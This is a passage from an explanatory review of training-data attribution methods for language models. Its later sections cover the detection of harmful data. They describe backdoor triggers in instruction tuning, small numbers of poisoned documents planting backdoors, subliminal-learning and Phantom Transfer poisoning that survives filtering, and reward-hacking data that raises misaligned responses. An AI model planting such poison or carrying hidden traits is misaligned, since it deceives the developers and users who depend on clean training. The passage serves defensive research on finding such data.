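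Repetition made tracing harder. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the share of true sources that TRAK recovered fell from about 90 to below 10 per cent. For EK-FAC, an influence-function method, the share fell from 70 to 45 per cent. With distractors, TRAK recovered almost nothing. BM25 did well throughout, because the functions' invented names are easy to match.

Yu and colleagues traced the problem to averaging each document's score over all its tokens. Suppose five tokens in a 200-token document state the fact and score 1 each, while the other tokens score 0. The document's average is 0.025, so an irrelevant document whose tokens all score 0.03 ranks above it. If the average includes only the ten highest-scoring tokens, the first document scores 0.5 and the second still scores 0.03.

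The usual loss makes this worse, since it gives small gradients to tokens that the model predicts confidently, and after training these include the answer. In the setting with distractors, Yu and colleagues' log-odds correction raised Grad-Dot's recall from 1 to 35 per cent. Counting only the top ten tokens instead raised it to 30 per cent, and the two changes together raised it to 100 per cent. In another task, where the model learns rules for sorting objects, the usual loss gave the highest scores to the names of the objects, and one true source document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. With the log-odds, the words that state the outcome scored highest, and that document rose to 12th.

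They also retrained models on FTRACE-TREX without the highest-ranked documents. When they removed the most documents, the log-odds correction increased the drop in factual accuracy from 8 to 40 per cent for TRAK. Using the correction and counting only the top ten tokens increased the drop from 7 to 23 per cent for Grad-Dot and from 30 to 46 per cent for EK-FAC. Most of this improvement came from the correction, as counting fewer tokens changed the drop by at most six points in either direction. This is good evidence that the correction finds text the model's answers depend on, at least after fine-tuning. All the test answers were a single token long, so the results may not hold for longer statements.

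### Which layers to compare

Pruthi and colleagues often used only the last layer's gradients to save computation. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) argues that this overestimates influence in text models because of a cancellation effect. Suppose 500 training texts each raise a last-layer weight by 0.01 and another 500 each lower it by 0.01. The weight ends where it started, but each text's gradient for that weight still contributes to the dot product used to measure the text's influence.

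The paper proposes using TracIn with the gradients of the word embeddings instead. These form the model's first layer, a table with one row of numbers for each word. A text's gradient is zero in every row whose word doesn't occur in the text, so the dot product of two texts reduces to a sum over the words they share:

Σ ∇ᵥℓ(*z*) · ∇ᵥℓ(*z*′), over the words *v* that occur in both texts.

Here ∇ᵥℓ(*z*) is the gradient of the loss on *z* with respect to the row for word *v*. This gradient is zero for most words, which keeps the computation manageable even for a large vocabulary. Texts with different words also change different rows, so their updates interfere less. The score depends on context as well as shared words, because each row's gradient passes back through all the other layers and depends on the rest of the text and its label. For example, the word "bank" gets a different gradient in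 a text about rivers than in one about loans. But two texts that share no words always score zero, however similar their meaning.

*First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) disputes the theory behind this choice. Its measurements in several language models show that averaging cancellation over a layer's many parameters hides the individual weights where it is strong. The paper also proves that including weights with high cancellation can improve TracIn's scores, so low cancellation is not a reliable reason to prefer a layer. Intuitively, a weight that some texts push up and others push down can help separate proponents from opponents.

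TrackStar does the opposite, using every layer except the word embeddings. Its results with an 8-billion-parameter model show that a method can work well without them, though the results don't include a direct comparison of the two choices.

### Choosing fine-tuning data with gradients

*LESS* (2024) adapts TracIn to choose data for instruction tuning, the stage of fine-tuning in which a model learns to follow instructions from example answers. The user supplies a few examples of a target task and a large pool of candidate examples. LESS first trains the model briefly on a random sample of the pool and saves several checkpoints. It then scores each candidate *z* against a target example *z*′ with

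Σ ηᵢ cos(Γᵢ(*z*), ∇ℓ(*w*ᵢ, *z*′)), over the checkpoints *i* = 1 to *k*,

where Γᵢ(*z*) is the update that the Adam optimiser would make from the candidate's gradient. Without this adjustment, the score would be the same as GAS. The target's gradient needs no adjustment, because the fall in the target's loss depends on its plain gradient and on how far the parameters actually move.

Adam's scaling can greatly change a ranking. Suppose a candidate's gradient is (0.01, 1) and the target's is (1, 0), so their cosine similarity is 0.01. Adam divides each parameter's gradient by its usual size. If that size is about 0.01 for the first parameter and 1 for the second, the candidate moves both parameters equally far. Ignoring momentum, its adjusted gradient is (1, 1), which has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the target.

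The cosine keeps the length of an answer from dominating the score. If an answer's loss is the average over its tokens, and the tokens' gradients have norm 1 and unrelated directions, the gradient of a 100-token answer has a norm of only about 0.1, compared with 1 for a one-token answer. A dot product would therefore favour short answers just because they are short. If the loss were a sum over the tokens, the dot product would favour long answers.

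The cosine may not remove the effect entirely, since later research found that LESS scores still track answer length. This may be because averaging over many tokens also cancels noise, so a long answer's gradient can point more clearly in the direction it shares with the target.

Models fine-tuned on the 5 per cent of the data that LESS selected scored 2 to 5 points higher than models fine-tuned on a random 5 per cent, and often did better than models fine-tuned on the full pool. Data selected with one model also helped other models. The LESS paper argues that the method picks examples that need the same kind of reasoning as the target task, while search methods such as BM25 pick examples on similar topics. The higher scores don't establish this, because the examples could also help by teaching the model the answer format the benchmark expects.

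### Format and wording

In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested whether gradients reflect the task or the form of the answer. They rewrote five benchmarks, covering trivia, reading, school mathematics, science and computer code, in seven answer formats. In one format, the model judges a statement true or false, and in another it answers yes or no. In four more, it picks one of four options, and these formats differ in how the options are labelled, such as A to D or 1 to 4. In the last, it writes JSON, a structured data format. This gave 35 datasets, any two of which shared a task, a format or neither.

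Kim and colleagues computed the gradient of the answer for 64 examples from each dataset, then averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of gradients from two different datasets. They left out the word embeddings so that shared answer words could not directly make the gradients similar. To correct for noise, they divided the average by √(*c*₁*c*₂), where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the average cosines within the two datasets. For example, if the average between two datasets is 0.02 and the average within each is 0.05, the corrected similarity is 0.02/0.05 = 0.4.

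The corrected cosine was about 0.4 between different benchmarks in the same answer format. It was about 0 when the same benchmark was put in two different kinds of format, no higher than for pairs that shared neither task nor format. The pattern held in eight models from four families, with 1 billion to 13 billion parameters, and from early pretraining to the finished chat models.

Kim and colleagues found the same preference in the data that LESS had selected for three benchmarks, although the pool contained no data from any of them. For a multiple-choice benchmark, single-letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the selection as in the pool. For a benchmark that uses step-by-step reasoning, examples with such reasoning were 2.4 times as common, and for a benchmark with short answers, such answers were 1.9 times as common.

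These results weaken the claim that LESS recognises shared reasoning, but they don't show that its selections are bad. Kim and colleagues accept that examples in the right format can raise benchmark scores. The experiment also provides little evidence about fact tracing, because it averages over whole datasets, and at most 64 of the 4,096 pairs behind each average involve the same question. A sentence that states a fact could still have a gradient close to that of a question about it, even if the two datasets' gradients share no overall direction.

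Smaller changes also affect the scores. In *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, Gu, Pang and Shen (2026) made five versions of the target examples that differed only in minor wording or layout. They selected the top 5 per cent of the training pool for each version and measured the overlap between the selections. Overlap is the number of examples in both selections divided by the number in either. Two selections of 100 examples that share 50 have an overlap of 50/150, or 33 per cent.

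The correction, CIGA, selects one layer whose gradients are large and change little between the versions, and computes the cosine similarity only at that layer. It then combines this ranking with a second one, which uses a separate text-embedding model to measure how close each candidate is in meaning to the target. The table shows the average overlap between selections.

| Model and target task | LESS | TracIn | CIGA |
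|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B), average of five tasks | 48% | 49% | 58% |
| Qwen3 (4B), average of five tasks | 40% | 36% | 49% |
| Llama 2, HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 23% | 28% | 49% |
| Qwen3, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13% | 18% | 22% |
| Qwen3, TyDiQA (questions in many languages) | 63% | 37% | 50% |

CIGA made the selections more stable on average, but it did worse than LESS on TyDiQA with Qwen3, and its selections for mathematics still overlapped little. Most of the gain came from choosing a layer, since removing the second ranking lowered the average overlap by only about two percentage points for each model. The chosen layers were always near the middle, between 12 and 16 of 32 in Llama 2 and between 18 and 23 of 36 in Qwen3, which is another reason to doubt a general rule of using the first or last layer.

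A method that always returned the same list would have perfect overlap, so Gu and colleagues also tested whether the selections were good by fine-tuning models on the selected data. CIGA had the highest average score of the selection methods on both models, but it beat random selection by only 2.1 points for Llama 2 and 1.0 for Qwen3. Its improvement over LESS was statistically significant only for Llama 2. Gu and colleagues changed only minor details of wording and layout, so it's unclear whether CIGA would also help with larger differences, such as letters versus JSON. An investigator can run the same stability check on any suspicious output by rewording the input a few times and seeing which training examples stay near the top.

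### Pooling scores by topic and format

In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) averaged scores over large groups of documents because they considered the scores of individual documents too noisy to interpret. They studied OLMo3-7B, a language model with public training data, and sorted web documents into 576 groups, one for each combination of 24 topics and 24 formats. They sampled up to 10,000 documents per group, about 5.7 million in total, and used TrackStar to score them against four benchmarks. SocialIQA tests reasoning about social situations, and ARC-Challenge tests scientific reasoning. The other two test knowledge, one of the social sciences and the other of science and mathematics.

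Averaging 10,000 scores with independent errors reduces the typical error to a hundredth of a single score's. But if gradients are biased towards a certain format, the average for every group in that format will still be too high.

SocialIQA had a very different profile from the other benchmarks. Its scores across the 576 groups correlated at no more than 0.22 with those of any other benchmark, while the other three correlated with each other at 0.53 or higher. Documents about literature and social life supported SocialIQA but counted against the others, which relied more on technical documentation. SocialIQA's highest-scoring formats were customer support, FAQs, and question-and-answer forums. Matlin and colleagues interpret the profile as evidence that social reasoning draws on narrative and interpersonal text. But SocialIQA also consists of questions and answers, so Kim and colleagues'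 results suggest that this shared form could explain part of the profile. The highest-scoring group, customer-support pages about literature, is also hard to explain by content alone.

To check the scores, Matlin and colleagues used unlearning, which trains a finished model to forget chosen documents. Within each topic, they compared forgetting the documents with the highest scores for a benchmark with forgetting random ones. If the scores are right, forgetting the high-scoring documents should lower accuracy on that benchmark more. It clearly did for SocialIQA. The evidence was weak for knowledge of science and mathematics, and there was no significant difference for the social sciences. For ARC-Challenge, forgetting high-scoring documents typically lowered accuracy slightly less than forgetting random ones.

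The check therefore supports the scores for one benchmark out of four. It also tested only the choice of documents within a topic, so it is not direct evidence for differences between formats. The whole project took about 37,000 GPU-hours, a lot of compute for a map that can't identify single documents.

### Whether attribution methods agree

If different methods ranked the same documents highly, an investigator could use the one that needs the least compute. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares 12 methods on seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on five datasets. Four methods use gradients, either plain, normalised, adjusted for Adam, or adjusted with a Hessian. The others use the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models, or shared words, as BM25 does. Each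 comparison covers 1,000 randomly chosen documents.

Methods that use different kinds of information agreed little. The rank correlation between gradient methods and text-embedding methods was negligible, and results were similar across models and datasets. A quick text search is therefore a risky way to build a shortlist for a gradient method, since it can discard the documents the gradient method would have ranked first. Schoenegger and Roth advise anyone who needs a substitute that needs less compute to choose one from the same family.

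Even among gradient-based methods, the rankings often had low correlations. But when Schoenegger and Roth used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, the predictions were usually right more than 75 per cent of the time. They conclude that one method may still be a useful substitute for another when the correlation between their rankings is low.

This conclusion needs some caution, because their predictor can reverse its direction for each test input. If one method ranks the documents in exactly the opposite order to another, the predictor is still right every time. An accuracy of 75 per cent means that the two methods order about three quarters of the pairs the same way, or three quarters the opposite way. If the average correlation is close to zero, the methods must agree on some inputs and reverse each other's order on others. An investigator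 who doesn't know which case applies could mistake the strongest opponents of an output for its proponents.

Schoenegger and Roth also read the documents that four of the methods treated as most similar to each other. BM25 often matched documents because they repeated the same prompt template. The gradient method grouped examples by the kind of response they train the model to give. It sometimes grouped refusals of unsafe requests with statements of the model's knowledge cutoff date, which share no topic. Such a group could be informative to someone tracing a refusal, because both kinds of example train the model to give a fixed reply instead of doing a task. But the same grouping would put irrelevant documents near the top for someone tracing a fact.

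## Finding harmful training data in language models

An investigator tracing a fact can check whether a retrieved text states it, but harmful behaviour often has no such check. A chatbot's harmful answer may be hundreds of words long, unlike a classifier's single wrong label, and most of the answer's gradient reflects grammar, topic and format. The behaviour may also come from thousands of training examples that each contribute a little.

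### Content and style in long outputs

In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) traced whole passages generated by two small language models to their training data. They trained one model on Wikipedia abstracts, which have a fairly uniform style, and the other on books from Project Gutenberg, whose authors have very different styles.

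Their method, DABGO, makes two copies of the finished model. It trains one copy for ten steps to make the generated text more likely and the other for ten steps to make it less likely. A training example's score is the absolute difference between its losses under the two copies. If the total move is small, with size ε in each direction, the score is approximately

2ε |∇ℓ(*z*) · *F*⁻¹∇ℓ(*z*′)|,

where *z*′ is the generated text and *F* is a diagonal matrix that makes the steps smaller for parameters to which the model's predictions are sensitive. DABGO therefore estimates a rescaled dot product at a single checkpoint. Computing *F* takes one pass over the gradients of the training data, but scoring the training examples for a generated text then requires only their losses. The absolute value removes the sign, so the score doesn't separate proponents from opponents.

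To test the rankings, Berdoz and colleagues trained the finished model for one step on the highest-ranked examples and measured how much the probability of the generated text rose or fell.

| Training data | Method | Top 1 | Top 5 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | DABGO | 134% | 76% | 77% |
| Wikipedia | BM25 | 159% | 67% | 68% |
| Wikipedia | TrackStar | 4% | 7% | 10% |
| Wikipedia | Random examples | 2% | 5% | 9% |
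| Gutenberg | DABGO | 98% | 259% | 471% |
| Gutenberg | BM25 | 76% | 95% | 104% |
| Gutenberg | TrackStar | 62% | 51% | 61% |
| Gutenberg | Random examples | 43% | 46% | 43% |

On Wikipedia, the highest-ranked text had the largest effect. On Gutenberg, the effect of DABGO's selection grew almost fivefold between one passage and twenty, which Berdoz and colleagues take to mean that many passages influence style together. The two models also differ in other ways. For example, the Gutenberg model had less than a hundredth as much training text. In a small check on four generated texts, retraining without DABGO's top passages raised the loss more than retraining without those selected by the other methods.

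A hostile or flattering tone is more like a style than a fact, so an investigator will probably need many training examples to explain it.

### Filtering toxic examples

In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for attribution in language models that includes a search for toxic training data. They hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations from the UltraChat dataset. The unsafe examples came from one of three public collections, and the test inputs given to each method were other examples from the same collection. Jiao and colleagues confirmed that models trained on the mixture behaved unsafely more often than models trained on the harmless conversations alone.

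In a harder version, the harmless data also contain safe answers to toxic prompts, such as refusals. Developers add these answers to real training data to make models safer, so a filter should leave them in. The table shows the AUPRC averaged over the three collections, first without and then with the safe answers. Rep-Sim compares the model's internal representations of two texts and needs no gradients.

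| Method | Pythia (1B) | Llama 3.2 (1B) | Llama 3.1 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-Dot | 0.52 → 0.33 | 0.55 → 0.30 | 0.37 → 0.23 |
| Grad-Cos | 0.58 → 0.47 | 0.69 → 0.51 | 0.57 → 0.44 |
| LESS | 0.70 → 0.52 | 0.70 → 0.48 | 0.63 → 0.37 |
| EK-FAC | 0.57 → 0.31 | 0.61 → 0.33 | not run |
| Rep-Sim | 0.67 → 0.50 | 0.76 → 0.60 | 0.99 → 0.59 |

A random ranking would score below 0.01, so all the methods found useful information. Grad-Cos beat Grad-Dot in all six comparisons, just as normalised gradients did better on poisoned classifiers. However, Rep-Sim beat Grad-Cos in all six and LESS in four.

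Two text classifiers did even better on the harder version. WildGuard, a language model trained by other researchers to recognise harmful text, scored 0.83 without the lookalikes and 0.82 with them. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.78 and 0.77. These classifiers' scores don't depend on which model is under investigation. One of the three collections comes from WildGuard's developers, which may have raised its score. But not all classifiers did well, since OpenAI's moderation tool scored only 0.27 and 0.25.

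According to Jiao and colleagues, the attribution scores drop because they are sensitive to style. A refusal and a harmful answer to the same prompt can use similar language, even though they teach the model opposite behaviour. The drop is consistent with the finding that gradients of different tasks are similar mainly when the answers share a format.

The benchmark counts an example as a correct find if its content is unsafe, so it favours methods that recognise unsafe content. A method could lose points for giving a high rank to a harmless-looking example that did make the model less safe. As a more direct test, Jiao and colleagues retrained models without the 30 examples that a method ranked as most toxic, and report that removing the examples ranked highest by LESS made the models safer. The benchmark defines a score for a single set of model parameters, so it wasn't designed to measure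 how much using several checkpoints improves attribution.

These results support running a good classifier first when the harm is visible in the text. The case for comparing gradients is stronger when a classifier finds nothing and the harmful behaviour remains.

### Poisoned instructions

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) studies backdoors in instruction tuning, using models fine-tuned on data where some instructions end with a trigger phrase and have harmful answers. The test input is an instruction with a trigger, and only training examples with the same trigger count as correct.

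Influence functions identified the poisoned instructions accurately when the data contained one type of trigger, but their accuracy fell substantially as the number of types increased. Rep-Sim remained fairly accurate. A likely reason for the drop is that examples with different triggers teach similar harmful answers. With one trigger, a method can find the poisoned examples by matching their answers, but with several it also has to match the few tokens that form the trigger. Influence-based methods had similar trouble with the classifier backdoor in which only some of the planted pictures counted as correct.

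Poisoned documents can also be a tiny share of the data. Davies and Gal (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, report that as few as 250 documents can plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest model had over 20 times as much training data as the smallest, yet the attacker needed no more documents to poison it.

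A fixed number of poisoned documents is harder to find in a larger dataset. Suppose a method ranks all 250 poisoned documents above 99.9 per cent of the clean ones. In a dataset of 5 million documents, about 5,000 clean documents could still rank above the poisoned ones. In a dataset 20 times as large, that number rises to about 100,000. But because the backdoor comes from a small set of documents, an investigator who finds them can remove its source without discarding much other data.

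### Imitating gradient rankings with a smaller model

Scoring datasets of this size with gradients takes a lot of computation. Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026) reduce it in *Influcoder* by training a small text encoder to predict the rankings. The encoder turns each text into a short list of numbers, called an embedding, and the cosine similarity of two embeddings is the predicted influence.

Kachler and colleagues first compute gradients at one checkpoint of the target model for a sample of training examples and test inputs. They use LoRA parameters and only the tokens of the response, because they found these gradients more informative than ones that include the prompt. They then train the encoder on the cosine similarities between these gradients, using the loss

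α(1 − *r*) + (1 − α)*K*.

Here *r* is the correlation between the predicted and actual similarities in a batch, and α sets the balance between the two terms. To compute *K*, they convert each test input's scores into shares that add up to 1, with higher scores getting larger shares, and measure how far the predicted shares are from the actual ones. The first term aligns the whole ranking, and the second puts more weight on the highest scores.

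On instruction data for Qwen3-4B, an encoder with 68 million parameters scored examples 35 times as fast as LoGRA on the target model and 18 times as fast as LoGRA on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which an investigator might use instead of the target to save compute. After training on only 300 examples, the encoder matched the target's ranking better than any of the smaller Qwen models did. Including training time, the encoder took less total time than LoGRA on the 1.7-billion-parameter model after about 25,000 scored examples.

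Each embedding has 512 numbers, so at four bytes per number a million examples take up about 2 gigabytes. The size doesn't grow with the target model.

Kachler and colleagues also tested the encoder on one of DATE-LM's three toxic collections, with Pythia-1B as the target and 66 toxic examples in a pool of 10,000. The times in the table are for the version without lookalikes.

| Method | AUPRC without lookalikes | AUPRC with lookalikes | Time |
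|---|---|---|---|
| Influcoder | 0.71 | 0.65 | 125 s, plus 351 s of setup |
| Encoder of the same kind without this training | 0.55 | 0.54 | 126 s |
| Rep-Sim | 0.42 | 0.40 | 227 s |
| Grad-Cos | 0.69 | 0.63 | 1,476 s |
| LESS | 0.76 | 0.66 | 4,727 s |

Influcoder kept most of LESS's accuracy and took about a tenth of the time, including setup. On a separate fact-tracing task, it placed 46 per cent of the relevant texts in its top 50, compared with 50 per cent for LESS.

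Influcoder did slightly better than Grad-Cos, even though it learned from gradient cosines. This may be because its training sample included toxic conversations from other collections, which could have taught it to recognise toxic text directly. The gradient methods also clearly beat Rep-Sim here, but Rep-Sim beat Grad-Cos in the averages across DATE-LM's three collections, so which method looks best depends on the toxic data used.

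Kachler and colleagues report that the encoder's accuracy drops significantly on kinds of data it was not trained on. An investigator studying a new kind of harmful behaviour would have to compute new gradients and retrain the encoder. The encoder also learns any biases in the gradient cosines, including any tendency to be higher for examples that share a format.

### Traits that the text does not show

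Developers often train a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, a process called distillation. The student can pick up traits of the teacher that the outputs don't mention, which researchers call subliminal learning. Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* describes an experiment from a study published in *Nature* in April 2026. The researchers prompted GPT-4.1 to prefer owls, had it write sequences of numbers, filtered out any reference to owls, and trained a student on the rest. The student named owls as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for students of a neutral teacher.

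In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trace subliminal learning in two open models to a single steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's internal activations. If they are right, many examples that look unrelated could each push the student model slightly in the same direction.

Subliminal learning usually needs a teacher and student built on the same underlying model. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted it into a poisoning attack that works across different models. They report that even a defender who knows exactly how the attacker made the poison can't filter it out. The attack also worked after another model paraphrased every example.

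A forum post, *why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail*, offers several hypotheses for why traits survive the filtering of fine-tuning data. One is that some examples show the trait too mildly for a filter to catch, though closer reading might still find them. Another is subliminal learning, where the text may have nothing to do with the trait, so even close reading of individual examples may not reveal it.

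### Weak scores and their averages

Individual scores can fail on such data. Suppose a dataset contains 4,000 poisoned examples whose gradients have an average cosine similarity of 0.01 with the gradient of the unwanted output, while the average for clean examples is 0. Differences in topic, wording and format add random variation to the similarities in both groups, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A randomly chosen poisoned example then outranks a randomly chosen clean one only about 56 per cent of the time, so many of the top-ranked examples are clean.

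The average score of all 4,000 poisoned examples is much more precise. If the scores vary independently, its standard error is 0.05/√4,000, or about 0.0008, so the average of 0.01 is more than 12 standard errors above zero. Comparing whole datasets can therefore reveal that one of them promotes the behaviour, even though it can't identify which examples do.

Averaging does not remove format bias that the examples share, so a fair comparison needs clean examples that match the poisoned ones in everything except the trait. The best match is a clean answer to the same prompt, because subtracting the two scores also removes much of the variation caused by the topic. Investigators rarely have such pairs outside an experiment.

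The effect of a group of training examples can also differ from the sum of their individual effects. Kachler and colleagues describe AirRep, an earlier encoder that learns from thousands of small training runs and combines the embeddings of a set of examples to capture such effects. Influcoder scores each example separately, so it suits a search for individual sources but not for effects that depend on the group.

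### GradDiff and the Phantom Transfer data

In *GhostBusters*, a report published on the forum LessWrong on 26 November 2026, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda used the Phantom Transfer data to test whether attribution can find a trait of this kind. They note that simple methods, such as asking a language model to judge each document, can work well when the behaviour is obvious from the text, but much less well when the signal is subtle and spread across the data. They report that GradDiff, an unsupervised method, can identify the poisoned trait.

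Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026) gives further details, but it is an AI-written summary of the forum report, so its figures need checking against the original. In the experiments, Gemma 3 12B was both teacher and student. A prompt made the teacher favour Ronald Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin or the United Kingdom, and it then answered ordinary instructions. The data contained 4,000 poisoned responses, each with a clean counterpart.

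GradDiff's name and the paired data suggest that it contrasts the gradients of the poisoned responses with those of their clean counterparts. This would cancel much of what the two responses in each pair share and let a weak direction common to many pairs add up, as in the calculation above. GradDiff's labels for its findings were British spelling, devotional language, US politics and Soviet history. The labels from ActDiff, a rival method, were less clearly connected to the four subjects.

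An investigator could use these labels to decide which area to look into, though "US politics" is less specific than "favours Reagan". GradDiff produced them without being given the subject. TracIn and GAS need a test input, so an investigator can't use them until someone has noticed the unwanted behaviour or has suspicious outputs to check.

Rosser and colleagues used other methods to find the documents that mattered most, including MAGIC, which differentiates through the training run, and SwapMagic, a new method that chooses which poisoned documents to replace with their clean twins. The poisoned student mentioned its subject 63 per cent of the time. The table shows this rate after replacing 1 per cent of the poisoned documents, and in a reverse experiment that put poisoned documents into half of a clean dataset.

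| Choice of documents | Mentions after replacing 1% of the poison | Mentions after poisoning half of a clean dataset |
|---|---|---|
| SwapMagic | 31% | 66% |
| MAGIC | 37% | 9% |
| Language model as judge | 54% | 5% |
| Random | 61% | 0% |

SwapMagic halved the rate by replacing 1 per cent of the poisoned documents. If every poisoned document contributed equally and the contributions added up, the rate would have fallen by less than one percentage point. Some documents therefore matter far more than others, at least in this setting, even though they aren't easy to recognise from their text.

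The contributions don't simply add up either. A random half of the poison mixed with clean data produced no mentions, while the full set produced a mention rate of 63 per cent. A commenter on the forum post *phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning* suggests that clean data may actively counteract the poison. This could also help explain why replacing a poisoned document with its clean twin generally worked better than deleting it.

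Barlark reports that Rosser and colleagues describe the Phantom Transfer data as an unrealistically favourable test, because it makes the effects of small changes to the training run unusually easy to estimate. Their methods also took a lot of time and computation, which may make them hard to apply to frontier models. Preliminary results in more realistic settings were negative. Barlark doesn't link these results to GradDiff in particular, but reports no evidence that it works outside the test data.

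### Clean data that activates the poison

Adding clean data can also strengthen the effect of poisoned data. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on examples of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. The prompt in these examples told the model that its only goal was to pass the grading script. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned responses to other questions about 7 per cent of the time, roughly as often as before training. When the researchers mixed in clean examples with a normal prompt, so that only 20 per cent of the data was poisoned, the rate rose to 16 per cent under the grading-script prompt but didn't change under a normal prompt.

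One proposed explanation of the effect uses a regression model. In the poisoned data, the task and the trigger always occur together, so the model can associate the trait mostly with the task. Clean examples of the same task without the trait rule this out, and the model associates the trait with the trigger instead.

Adding clean examples to poisoned training data can strengthen a model's response to the trigger, as a linear model with two parameters shows. The first input measures the task, the second measures the trigger, and an output of 1 means that the model shows the trait. Poisoned examples have the input (3, 1) and the label 1. With squared loss, gradient descent on these examples alone takes the parameters from (0, 0) to (0.3, 0.1), so the trigger without the task gives an output of only 0.1. Adding clean examples with the input (3, 0) and the label 0 moves the solution to (0, 1),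 and the trigger alone then gives an output of 1.

The test input is the trigger alone, (0, 1), so its gradient is nonzero only in the second parameter, while the gradient of a clean example is nonzero only in the first. Their dot product is zero at every checkpoint, so TracIn and GAS assign the clean examples a score of zero, although the backdoor would hardly exist without them. The clean examples contribute only by changing how later steps on the poisoned examples update the model, and these scores omit that indirect effect.

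TracIn and GAS rank the poisoned examples first in this model, so an investigator using either method would still find them. But the investigator might then train a model on those examples alone, see no harmful behaviour, and wrongly clear them. A safer check is to remove them from the full dataset and retrain on the rest.
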